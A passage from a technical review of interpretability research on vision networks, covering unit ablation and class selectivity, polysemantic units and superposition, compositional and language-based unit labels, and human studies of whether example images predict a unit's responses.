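| Points of accuracy lost without each | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 |

Within each layer, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance is 1, but across all six units it is −0.54. Amjad's team also found that selectivity and information were poor guides to importance when they pooled the layers of their own networks. When they analysed each layer separately in networks with ReLU, removing the more informative and selective units generally did more damage.

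They argue that this resolves the conflict with Morcos's result, but it probably explains only part of the conflict. Morcos and colleagues had also looked at each layer separately, and in their CIFAR-10 networks the negative correlation came mostly from within the early layers. Later layers showed no relationship. Amjad's networks were all fully connected, and the positive relationship was weak in those with batch normalization, which Morcos's convolutional networks also used.

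### Training networks to be less selective

Even a perfect ablation experiment can't show that a network had to develop a unit like the one removed. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that ablation removes a unit from a network that was trained with it, so the damage shows only that the other units had come to depend on it.

To test that, Leavitt and Morcos changed the training objective to

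loss = cross-entropy − α μ<sub>SI</sub>

Cross-entropy, the usual objective, is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. μ<sub>SI</sub> is the mean class selectivity index over layers. Since training minimises the loss, a negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The team trained 20 networks from different starting weights for each setting, using CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

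| Network | Selectivity cut by a factor of | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 | +2 points |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 3 | no significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | no significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 20 | −2 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 5 | −0.5 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 10 | −1 point |

On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6% as mean selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy significantly even at the weakest reward tested, and the strongest reward lowered it to about 25%. The team checked whether the reward had produced units that respond to very few images or none, and found that neither explained the loss.

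These results are strong evidence that a network doesn't need much class selectivity in its units to classify well. They are compatible with the ablation results. The bed unit matters to the AlexNet that has it, but another network could presumably learn to recognise bedrooms from a pattern over many units.

The penalty might leave a network's selective features intact but rotate them onto directions that don't match single units. Leavitt and Morcos tested for this with canonical correlation analysis, which compares two layers by finding the weighted sums of units that correlate best between them. Rotating a layer doesn't change the result, so if the penalty had only caused a rotation, a penalised network should be as similar to an ordinary network as to another penalised one. Penalised networks were less similar to ordinary networks than to each other at every penalty strength except the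 weakest. Raising the units' baseline responses could also lower the index, but canonical correlation analysis ignores added constants, so higher baselines can't explain the difference.

The team also searched each layer for the weighted sums of units with the highest class selectivity. The highest selectivity they found fell as the penalty grew, which suggests that the penalty removed most of the selectivity rather than spreading it across units. But it stayed nearly the same in the last two convolutional layers, where the penalty seems to have made only the individual units less selective. This is expected so close to the output, since the final layer has to separate the classes by taking weighted sums.

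### Class selectivity is not concept selectivity

All of these indices measure selectivity for the classes the network was trained to recognise, but a unit can encode a concept perfectly without being selective for any one class. For example, six of CIFAR-10's ten classes are animals, so a unit that turns on for every animal and nothing else has a class selectivity index of only 0.29. A unit that responds only to vertical edges has an index of 0 if those edges are equally common in all ten classes.

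Leavitt and Morcos's penalty therefore penalizes the animal unit somewhat and the edge unit not at all. Their results show that a network can classify images with very little class selectivity, but not whether it can do so without units for edges, curves or fur. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their ablation study, which didn't measure selectivity for features other than classes.

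The kind of selectivity matters most in early layers. A 2018 study by Ukita, described by Amjad and colleagues, found that removing orientation-selective units from early layers hurt classification more than removing unselective ones. Removing units from deeper layers had little overall effect. In the early layers of Morcos's networks, by contrast, units that were more selective for classes tended to be less important. This would make sense if many classes depend on edges and few early units carry useful information about any single class.

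Similarly, in late layers of the VGG-16 that Bau and colleagues studied, units that were important for many classes matched concepts better than units important for one class or none. For example, snow helps the network recognise several kinds of scene, so a unit that detects snow well need not be selective for any one of them.

Leavitt and Morcos propose a test that would address concepts directly. If a network depends on its curve units, removing them should lower accuracy on round objects, and removing the most selective ones should lower it most. If the network relies more on curve information spread across units, removing a direction that combines many units should lower accuracy more than removing any single unit. A fair test would need held-out images, because a direction fitted to the data can always match the best single unit by putting all its weight on that unit.

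### Newer causal tests

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats a unit's selectivity and its causal contribution as separate questions. It draws on neuroscience, where researchers first found face-selective cells and only later showed, by disabling or stimulating them, that they contribute to seeing faces. In recent experiments on networks, researchers increasingly choose units for a particular purpose and then check whether removing them has the expected effect.

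*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) reconstructs an image from each unit's activations on a photograph of a Birman cat, then ranks the units by the share of the reconstruction's energy that falls on the tail. Removing the highest-ranked units first affected the network's predictions more than removing the lowest-ranked first. A ranking based on one photograph also worked for other photographs of Birmans. This tests a more specific prediction than "a selective unit should matter", but only for one part of one breed.

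*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports results for faces that resemble those from the brain. Suppressing the 10% of units most selective for faces in the model's vision network impaired its recognition of faces, and suppressing the units for other categories did not have the same effect. The model's designers arranged its units on a sheet, as in the cortex, so that similar units lie close together. That arrangement may itself encourage specialised groups, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary convolutional networks.

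*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) compares choosing units by how active they are with choosing them by how much they contribute to the output. The second method groups units whose contributions occur together. For the ImageNet class "black widow", removing 2% of the units chosen by contribution greatly reduced accuracy for that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the chosen units produced networks that could recognise only the target class. Across a random sample of classes, making the network unable to recognise a class required removing fewer units when they were chosen by contribution than by activity. Some advantage is expected, because contribution already includes the effect on the output that ablation measures. But the result also means that a unit's activity, which is all that Network Dissection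 and the class selectivity index use, leaves out information needed to predict which abilities the network will lose when units are removed.

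## Why do some units respond to several unrelated things?

A unit can matter to a network without fitting any single description. The best-known example is the GoogLeNet unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, an introductory article, calls it a neuron that "just happened to get two unrelated features attached to it". Researchers disagree about whether such combinations are accidents or a way for the network to store more features than it has units. Before asking that, they need to know that the features are unrelated.

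### Telling a mixed unit from a broad one

Zhou and colleagues describe two less clear cases in a GoogLeNet trained on Places365. Unit 225 responds to horses and dogs, and unit 759 responds to white ellipsoids and jets. They call both "concept generalizations", which seems right. Horses and dogs are both four-legged animals. The body of a jet is smooth, pale and elongated, so unit 759 may simply respond to that shape.

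New images can test whether a unit encodes one shared property or several unrelated concepts. If unit 225 encodes four-legged animals, it should respond to cows and sheep. If unit 759 encodes a pale ellipsoid, it should respond to an egg or an airship. A polysemantic unit that encodes two concepts should respond to each, but not to other things that resemble both. Olah and colleagues looked for a property that cats and cars share and found none, though they could have missed one that has no name.

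Very different images can also show the same thing. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) grouped the images that most activate a unit and generated a separate picture for each group. The output unit for "grocery store" responds to both rows of produce and shop fronts. The network's designers assigned this unit one meaning, so it isn't polysemantic, but someone who saw only its top images might think it was.

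*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku et al., 2024) reports a similarly misleading case in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50. The images that most activate unit 271 show toy windmills and dogs. The unit seems to respond to triangles, which occur in the windmills' sails and the dogs' ears. The team used CLIP to judge how alike the images were, and it separated the dogs from the windmills, which made the unit look more mixed than it was.

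### Describing a unit with a formula

Network Dissection keeps only the best label for each unit, so it can't describe a unit that responds to both cats and cars. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, allow a label to be a formula that joins several concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They score a formula the same way Network Dissection scores a single concept, by the IoU between the unit's mask and the pixels that satisfy the formula.

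Suppose a unit's mask covers 5,000 pixels. Water covers 12,000 pixels, of which 3,000 are in the mask. Rivers, labelled separately, cover another 3,000, of which 1,000 are in the mask. Of these 15,000 water and river pixels, 9,000 are blue, but only 200 of the blue ones are in the mask.

| Formula | Pixels it covers | Pixels also in the mask | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 12,000 | 3,000 | 0.21 |
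| water OR river | 15,000 | 4,000 | 0.25 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 6,000 | 3,800 | 0.53 |

The last formula shows that the unit prefers muddy or grey water, which no single label could express.

With Broden's 1,197 concepts and three ways to join them (OR, AND, and AND NOT), there are about 4 million ways to write a formula with two concepts and 15 billion with three. Mu and Andreas therefore use beam search. They keep the ten best single concepts, join each to every other concept, keep the ten best results, and repeat up to a maximum length. *CoSy* (2024) notes that the researcher has to choose this length in advance.

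Beam search can miss the best formula. For example, a unit might respond to streets at night. Streets and night scenes each cover a large area, so both concepts score poorly alone. If neither is in the top ten, the search never tries "street AND night". La Rosa and colleagues speed up the search by estimating how well each formula could score, and prove that this shortcut never loses the best formula within the beam. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) extends the guarantee to all allowed formulas, and gives an example where the best one scores higher than anything beam search finds.

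In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, Mu and Andreas found that the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some rise is expected whatever the units encode, because a search that allows ten concepts also allows one, so its best possible score can't be lower. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain reflects what the units encode.

Adding a concept to a formula can raise its IoU even if the unit does not detect that concept. Adding "OR c" raises the score whenever the ratio of new pixels inside the mask to new pixels outside it is higher than the current IoU. If the IoU is 0.05, one new pixel inside the mask for every 19 outside is enough. The formula for a car unit could therefore score higher with "OR pavement" because cars stand on pavement, or with a rare concept whose few images happen to activate the unit. Searching for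 formulas on half of the images and scoring them on the other half would remove the gains due to chance, but not those from concepts that regularly appear together, such as cars and pavement.

A high score also doesn't show that the formula describes what the unit computes. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, criticises Mu and Andreas for not validating that it does. The form of the formula can't identify a polysemantic unit either, since "horse OR dog" and "cat OR car" have the same form. So Mu and Andreas had to read the formulas for 128 units themselves, and they judged that 31% of the units responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

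These formulas describe only the strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues instead search for a separate formula for each range of activations, using a mask of the pixels whose activation lies between two thresholds. They found that a unit's labels change with the strength of its response. For example, if a unit responded strongly to cats and weakly to cars, a search above one high threshold would return "cat", while theirs could return "cat" for the highest range and "car" for a lower one.

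### Superposition: more features than units

One explanation for polysemantic units is that a network has more useful features to store than it has units. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied this in a network small enough to analyse completely. Its input x is a list of n features, each of which is usually 0. The network has to compress them into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then recover them:

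h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(W<sup>T</sup>h + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that stores feature i. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, with more important features given more weight. If only feature i is present, the output for another feature j is

x′<sub>j</sub> = ReLU(W<sub>j</sub> · W<sub>i</sub> x<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>j</sub>)

The dot product W<sub>j</sub> · W<sub>i</sub> measures how much the two features interfere. It is 0 if their directions are at right angles, but m dimensions can hold only m such directions. A network with ReLU can store more features because ReLU removes negative interference completely, and a negative bias also removes weak positive interference.

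Five features can be represented in two dimensions by directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. If each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), directions of length 1.20 and a bias of −0.45 recover any feature perfectly when it is present alone, but errors appear when two are present together.

| Features present | Output for features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
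| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, the network recovers neither of the two features present and outputs one that is absent. Distributed codes have the same ambiguity when two items appear at once, which is why sparsity matters. The next table compares the pentagon with a network that stores two features perfectly and outputs the average value for the other three, assuming that features occur independently and are equally important.

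| Chance that each feature is present | Mean squared error, pentagon | Mean squared error, two features stored |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 1.51 | 0.75 |

Sharing units is worthwhile when features are rare, because the network benefits each time a feature appears alone and loses accuracy only when several appear together. Elhage and colleagues found this pattern in networks they trained. When all five features were always present, the network stored two and ignored three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

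In a larger layer, such as one with 256 units, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 1/16, so the layer can hold far more than 256 directions that barely interfere. This works well for concepts like cats and cars, which rarely appear at the same position in a photograph.

The pentagon explains why a layer might hold more features than it has units, but not why a particular unit responds to a particular pair of features. The pentagon would work equally well rotated to any angle, because no ReLU acts on its two hidden units. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, which makes the features' alignment with individual units matter. When features were common, units in these networks tended to encode one feature each. As features became rarer, units began to encode several.

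It is harder to tell whether the same thing happens in large image networks, because nobody has a list of their true features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, still presents superposition as one of the field's core hypotheses.

### Sharing by accident

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) argue in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that features can share units even when a layer has enough units for all of them, a case where superposition gives no reason for sharing. They studied a network much like the toy model above, but with at least as many hidden units as features and a penalty on hidden activity.

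Before training, each feature has a small random weight on every unit. The penalty is smaller when a feature is stored in one unit than when it is spread over many, so the largest weight tends to grow while the others shrink to zero. Each feature ends up on the unit where it started strongest, and two features can end up on the same unit.

If two features both have positive weights on the same unit, each falsely triggers the other's output, and training pushes them apart. But if one weight is positive and the other negative, the false signal is negative and the final ReLU removes it, so training does not push them apart.

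The number of such collisions follows from the same arithmetic as shared birthdays. If n features each pick one of m units at random, the expected number of pairs on the same unit is

n(n − 1) / 2m

With 100 features and 1,000 units, that is about five pairs, even though there are ten units for every feature. Roughly half of these pairs have opposite signs and can persist through training. With 2,000 units, there would still be two or three pairs before training and about one after it.

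The remedy therefore depends on why units are shared. If the layer has too few units for its features, removing the sharing without adding units would reduce accuracy. If the sharing is accidental, a different starting point or training penalty could separate the features without reducing accuracy. Widening the layer helps in both cases, but it reduces accidental sharing only slowly.

One could also check which features share a unit. Superposition works best for features that rarely occur together, whereas accidental pairs should be closer to random and should change when the network is trained from new starting weights. In GoogLeNet, one layer has a unit for cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that respond mainly to dogs. This looks like superposition, but each layer has its own random starting weights, so the car feature could also have ended up in those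 units by chance. A large network may contain both kinds of sharing.

### Splitting a unit by what feeds it

Whatever the cause, a polysemantic unit probably receives its different signals from different units in the layer below. Suppose the unit adds up five inputs, each with a weight of 1, and has a bias of −2.

| Image | Ears | Whiskers | Wheels | Windscreen | Shine | Unit's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
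| Cat | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

The output is the same for both images, but the inputs behind it are almost completely different. PURE uses this difference. For each of the 100 images that activate a unit most, Dreyer and colleagues multiply the activation of every unit in the layer below by its effect on the unit being studied:

R<sub>i</sub> = A<sub>i</sub> × ∂A<sub>k</sub> / ∂A<sub>i</sub>

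They then sort the 100 lists of contributions into two clusters and treat each cluster as a "virtual" unit. A new image belongs to whichever cluster its contributions are closest to.

In a ResNet-50, this separated one unit's responses into lipstick and boars, another's into printed letters and orcas, and a third's into badgers and the ketchup and mustard on a hot dog. The resulting groups were more coherent, as measured by CLIP, than groups based on the layer's own activations, an earlier approach by O'Mahony and colleagues. The team explains the difference using the example of a unit that responds to vegetation on the horizon. The layer's activations also register airplanes and boats elsewhere in the photographs, which are irrelevant to why this unit fired.

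Dreyer and colleagues estimate that "a few hundred of the 2048" units in this layer are more polysemantic than the rest, because clustering their images brought a larger improvement. Yet they describe three of five randomly chosen units as polysemantic. The sample is tiny, but the gap suggests that the count depends on how strictly one defines "unrelated". They also fix the number of clusters in advance. Using two clusters splits the images even for a unit with one meaning, and it failed to separate the meanings of units that seemed to have three.

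Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, turn the clusters into real units. Their method chooses the number of clusters from the data and gives each one a subunit with its own weights. If an input contributes clearly more to one cluster, that subunit gets its whole weight. Otherwise the subunits share the weight equally. In the example, one subunit gets ears and whiskers, the other gets wheels and windscreens, and each gets half the weight for shine and half the bias:

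- The cat subunit gives 4 + 3 + 1 − 1 = 7 for the cat and 0 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 for the car.
- The car subunit gives 0 for the cat and 5 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 7 for the car.

The subunits' weights and biases add up to the original unit's, so for any image their outputs add up exactly to the original unit's value before its ReLU, and the network's answers don't change. By contrast, sparse autoencoders, which learn a new set of features for a whole layer, reproduce the layer's activations only approximately.

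The team measured coherence (how similar the 100 images that most activate each unit are) and prediction (how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation across new images), both as percentages. DINOv2 is a vision transformer, which compares patches of an image with each other, and ConvNeXtV2 is a convolutional network.

| Network | Units | Coherence | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | original | 36.2 | 10.5 |
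| DINOv2 | split at random | 35.7 | 13.4 |
| DINOv2 | split by DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | original | 9.9 | 18.2 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | split by DUNE | 32.7 | 18.5 |

The random split shows that having more units isn't enough to explain the gains in DINOv2. In the convolutional network, each subunit's top images became far more alike, but a single concept predicted the subunits' activations hardly any better than before, and the difference of 0.3 is smaller than the variation between runs. So the method seems to have made what strongly activates each subunit more consistent, without making the subunit represent one concept across its whole range of activations. The method also works only for fully connected layers and convolutions with 1-by-1 filters, so it can't be used on any of the convolutional layers in AlexNet or VGG-16.

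### Was the unit the wrong thing to study?

If a unit splits cleanly into a cat subunit and a car subunit, the network may actually use the subunits rather than the whole unit. An experiment with a captioning model gives this some support. Bağcı and colleagues chose the units or subunits that most supported the presence of an object, such as a cake, and set them to zero. With original units, the object disappeared from 19% of the captions, and 78% of the other objects stayed. With subunits, it disappeared from 36% and 75% of the others stayed, so subunits gave more precise control over the captions.

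But the rest of the network receives only the sum. In the example, later layers receive a 7 for both the cat and the car, so they can distinguish the two only by using other units. The subunits explain why the unit responded, but the original unit is still the right thing to study to learn what later layers receive from it.

A clean split also doesn't show that the network treats the parts as separate features. If the layer below had separate units for windmills and dogs' ears, the unit for triangles would receive different inputs for each, and a clustering method could then split one abstract feature in two. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether the aim should be to separate what looks different to people or what is different to the model.

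Bağcı and colleagues also acknowledge that, because each unit is split separately, subunits from different units may encode the same concept, so a layer could end up with many cat subunits. This would be expected if the network stores "cat" as a direction across many units and each subunit is one piece of that direction. Applying the same method to random directions would help to test whether the subunits are specific to the units. If random directions split into equally coherent parts, that coherence comes from the layer below and reveals little about the units themselves.

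## How well do labels and example images predict what a unit responds to?

A label such as "airplane" is useful if it lets us predict how a unit will respond to images that weren't used to choose the label. Oikarinen and colleagues define the goal of a label as approximating, in terms people understand, the function from an image to the unit's activation. Example images can serve the same purpose, since someone who has seen the images that activate a unit most may be able to guess its response to a new one. Both labels and example images predict a unit's strongest activations fairly well and the rest much less well.

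### Labels without a fixed list of concepts

Network Dissection and the formulas that extend it can only use concepts that someone has already marked in images. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which describes a unit with a phrase in ordinary English. Such a phrase could in principle describe a unit that responds to grass near animals but not to grass elsewhere.

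MILAN starts from the 15 images that activate a unit most, with the active regions marked. To train it, its designers took about 20,000 units from seven vision networks and asked three people per unit what the marked regions had in common. One model learned from their answers how likely a person is to write description d for a set of regions E, and another learned how common d is in general. MILAN generates 50 candidates and keeps the one with the highest value of

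log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

The second term penalises phrases that would suit almost any unit.

*CLIP-Dissect* doesn't need people to describe units. It uses CLIP, the model that learned to match pictures with captions, and has three steps:

1. CLIP scores how well each word in a list fits each image in a collection. The list can be the 20,000 most common English words, and the images need no labels.
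2. The network under study processes the same images, and the researchers record the unit's average activation on each one.
3. They give the unit the word that best fits the images that activate it most.

The last step is difficult because general words fit many images. Suppose the two images that activate a unit most both show zebras, and CLIP gives "animal" a probability of 0.5 and "zebra" 0.4 for each. Multiplying each word's probabilities across the two images gives 0.25 for "animal" and 0.16 for "zebra", so the unit would get the label "animal". CLIP-Dissect therefore divides each product by the word's average product over all units in the layer. If that average is 0.05 for "animal" and 0.005 for "zebra", the results are 5 and 32, and the unit gets the label "zebra".

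The full method uses the top 100 images and gives lower-ranked ones less influence. If a word doesn't fit the top image at all, the method multiplies the word's product by 0.002, compared with 0.03 for the same mismatch with the hundredth image.

This rule makes CLIP-Dissect much more accurate. The output units of a ResNet-50 have known correct labels, which are the names of ImageNet's classes. CLIP-Dissect picked the right name out of 1,000 for 95% of these units with the rule, but for only 16% when it compared activations and CLIP's scores by cosine similarity instead. On a scene network, with Broden's images and concepts, CLIP-Dissect labelled 58% of the output units correctly, compared with 44% for Network Dissection.

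CLIP-Dissect can label a unit with a concept that appears in none of its images. Using a collection of small pictures without any dogs, it labeled 46 of 118 dog-breed output units with the correct breed. IoU can't do this, because a concept that appears in no image always scores 0.

The labelling method does less well on simple concepts in early layers. It labelled one unit "underwater" when the unit probably responds to blue, and another "zebra" when it probably responds to stripes. It also missed a unit that responds to white backgrounds. One reason is that the method averages each activation map, which loses the information about where in the image the unit responded.

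### Experts name the units of mammogram networks

The relevant patterns in medical images have technical names, so a list of common words is little help. Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018), in *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, asked specialists to name the units instead. They took four networks trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet and VGG-16, and trained them further to recognise cancer in pieces of mammograms. They then used Network Dissection's masks, without Broden's labels, to highlight the regions that activated each unit most.

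Two radiologists and a medical physicist judged whether these regions showed a recognisable phenomenon and described its relationship to breast cancer. The team compared the descriptions of 134 units with BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for reporting mammograms. Some units responded to masses with spiky edges, and others to calcium deposits or dense tissue. The networks learned to detect these patterns from labels that indicated only whether cancer was present, much as scene networks learn to detect lamps from scene labels alone.

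The study shows that experts can recognise what some units respond to, but not how common such units are. The team chose units partly because their top images contained cancer. Some units had no apparent connection with cancer, and others mixed masses with calcium deposits. The experts also co-wrote the paper, and the team didn't test whether the experts' labels predicted how the units responded to other mammograms.

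### Testing a label with generated images

People can judge a label by looking at the images that activate a unit most, as they did for Network Dissection. Raters in a study of CLIP-Dissect saw ten such images per unit and rated how well its labels fit them, with an average of 3.57 out of 5. But randomly chosen words averaged 2.61, so good and meaningless labels score close together on this scale.

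*CoSy* tests a label on new images instead. A text-to-image model generates pictures of whatever the label names, typically 50 of them. The network processes these pictures along with a control set of ordinary photographs. If the label is right, the generated pictures should activate the unit more. CoSy measures this in two ways:

- AUC, the probability that a random generated picture activates the unit more than a random control photograph. A score of 0.5 means no difference.
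- The difference between the mean activations on generated pictures and control photographs, divided by the standard deviation for the control photographs.

The team first checked that networks respond normally to generated pictures. For output units in four ImageNet networks, the correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random class names averaged between 0.44 and 0.49. They then tested labels for 50 random units in the second-to-last layer of each of several networks. INVERT, the labelling method by Bykov and colleagues, chooses concepts by AUC.

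| Average AUC | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

MILAN's labels did little better than random ones, although in tests by MILAN's designers they had agreed with human descriptions better than Network Dissection's did. This is partly because MILAN often produces phrases such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which a text-to-image model can't easily turn into a picture, even though a person might reasonably describe a unit's top images that way. INVERT has an advantage because CoSy scores its labels on the same measure INVERT uses to choose them.

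Labels also scored worse in the early layers of a ResNet-18 than in later ones. The early-layer labels may be wrong, or words and generated pictures may be poor ways to specify a simple pattern such as an edge at a particular angle.

### Which tests catch a wrong label?

CoSy is poor at catching labels that are too specific, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. Generated pictures of black cats would strongly activate the unit, and the control set would have too few other cats to lower the AUC much.

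Oikarinen and colleagues' sanity checks, which remove half of a concept's labels or double their number, expose this problem. To see why, suppose a unit is active for exactly 50 of 50,000 images. The table compares the correct label with one that covers only half of those images and one that covers all of them plus 50 others.

| Measure | Correct label | Too specific | Too general |
|---|---|---|---|
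| Share of active images that fit the label | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Raters who judge a unit's top images measure precision (the first row), so they can't detect a label that is too general. AUC barely changes for the label that is too specific, because the 25 active images without the label are far outnumbered by the nearly 50,000 inactive ones. Accuracy hardly changes in either case. In the experiments on real units, removing half of the labels noticeably lowered CoSy's form of AUC for only 53% of units, and its difference between means for 60%.

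A good measure can also fail because of how the images are chosen. Correlation passed both checks on randomly sampled images, but it failed to detect extra labels when half the sample came from the unit's strongest activations. Studies of language models often sample this way to save effort. The resulting comparison is similar to the one raters make when they see only top images.

If a polysemantic unit responds to both cats and cars, the label "cat" is too specific, but a test with generated images of cats would still give the label a high score. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that any test based only on generated images has this weakness, because the researcher doesn't know which control photographs also show the concept. A model such as CLIP could label those photographs so the researcher could calculate a correlation, but the model's labeling mistakes would affect the result.

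In *LINE* (2026), a language model revises a unit's label over several rounds. The paper still presents CoSy's two scores as a way to evaluate labels. LINE generates pictures of candidate concepts, so its labels may do better on a test with generated pictures than on one with photographs.

Another test is whether a label is useful for changing a network. In one experiment, MILAN's descriptions identified text-sensitive units in a classifier that had learned to associate written words with certain classes. Deleting these units made the classifier more robust to misleading words. This is good evidence that the labels picked out a relevant group of units, though some of the individual labels could still be wrong.

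### Can people predict a unit's response from example images?

A researcher can also skip the label and show people images that activate a unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how much this helps. They compared photographs with synthetic images made by adjusting an image step by step to increase a unit's activation.

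Participants saw reference images that activated a unit of GoogLeNet strongly and others that activated it weakly. They then saw two new photographs and had to choose the one that activated the unit strongly rather than weakly. Ten people took part in the main experiment and 23 in a follow-up.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | close to 50% (chance) |
| Synthetic | 82% |
| Photographs | 92% |

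Some correct answers are guesses. If a participant knows the answer on a share k of trials and guesses on the rest, the proportion correct is k + (1 − k)/2. k is therefore 0.84 at 92% accuracy and 0.64 at 82%.

Participants were also faster and more confident with photographs. Experts did no better than people without experience of such networks. Units that researchers had picked as especially interpretable were not significantly easier than random ones, so the result doesn't depend on careful selection. With only one strongly activating reference image, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and 65% for synthetic images.

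This design comes close to measuring usefulness as the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues defines it: the probability that a person predicts a model's behaviour correctly with an explanation, minus the probability without it. By that measure, the photographs added about 42 percentage points. However, Borowski and colleagues chose the new photographs from the extremes of each unit's activations to make the task as easy as possible, so the results are closer to an upper limit than to a typical case.

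### When synthetic images mislead

A network may also process synthetic images differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its synthetic images contain unrelated patterns while its responses to photographs stay almost the same.

They also tested an unaltered GoogLeNet. For each class, they generated a synthetic image for the output unit and compared the activations it produced in every earlier layer with those produced by photographs. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The synthetic images scored close to 0 in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, a synthetic image for a cat unit was about as similar to photographs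 of cats as photographs of airplanes are.

So a synthetic image can activate the right output unit through a different path in the network than photographs do. The test covers only output units, because their correct classes are known, and it does not measure how large the difference is for units in the middle of the network.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the images that activate a unit most and least are not enough to predict its other responses, unless we already know a lot about the unit. Suppose a unit's activation depends only on an image's brightness and rises from 0 for black to 1 for white. One such unit might reach 0.9 for dark grey, while another is still at 0.1 when the image is almost white. Both respond least to black and most to white, but they respond very differently to medium grey.

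The proof is about what can be guaranteed, so it doesn't contradict the finding that people score 82% when they use synthetic images. It also applies to extreme examples of any kind, including photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to form hypotheses about a unit rather than to confirm them.

### Are newer and larger networks easier to understand?

A larger network has more units, so it might store fewer features in each one. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether this makes its units easier to understand. The study used Borowski's task on nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The nine included vision transformers and a ResNet-50 trained to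 resist small, misleading changes to its input.

The team recruited more than 1,900 people on Mechanical Turk, who gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units. About 76,000 answers passed all the quality checks. With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for every network, and no network did better than GoogLeNet. The newer designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse. Photographs helped more than synthetic images for all seven networks tested with both. The team made no synthetic images for the two vision transformers because no method for doing so was generally accepted.

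Even for GoogLeNet, accuracy was lower than the 92% in Borowski's study. The two studies used different participants and selected units differently, so only the comparisons within each study are reliable.

These averages also don't show how quickly people's accuracy falls when the task gets harder. For two of the networks, the team kept the reference images the same but chose less extreme photographs for the question. In the mildest version, the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic images. Units that were easy in the original task were not reliably easy in the harder versions.

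In a collection of 1.2 million images, about 12,000 activate a unit more strongly than an image at the 99th percentile does. If the unit responded to only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, an image at that percentile would usually not show the class, and even perfect knowledge of the unit's concept wouldn't help. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a distinct group of strong responses and found that activations tapered off smoothly instead. The drop therefore seems to reflect a real gap in what people learn from a unit's top images.

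### Can a program replace the participants?

Testing people on every unit in a network is too expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that covering GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. They published their data so that others could develop an automatic score that agrees with human judgements.

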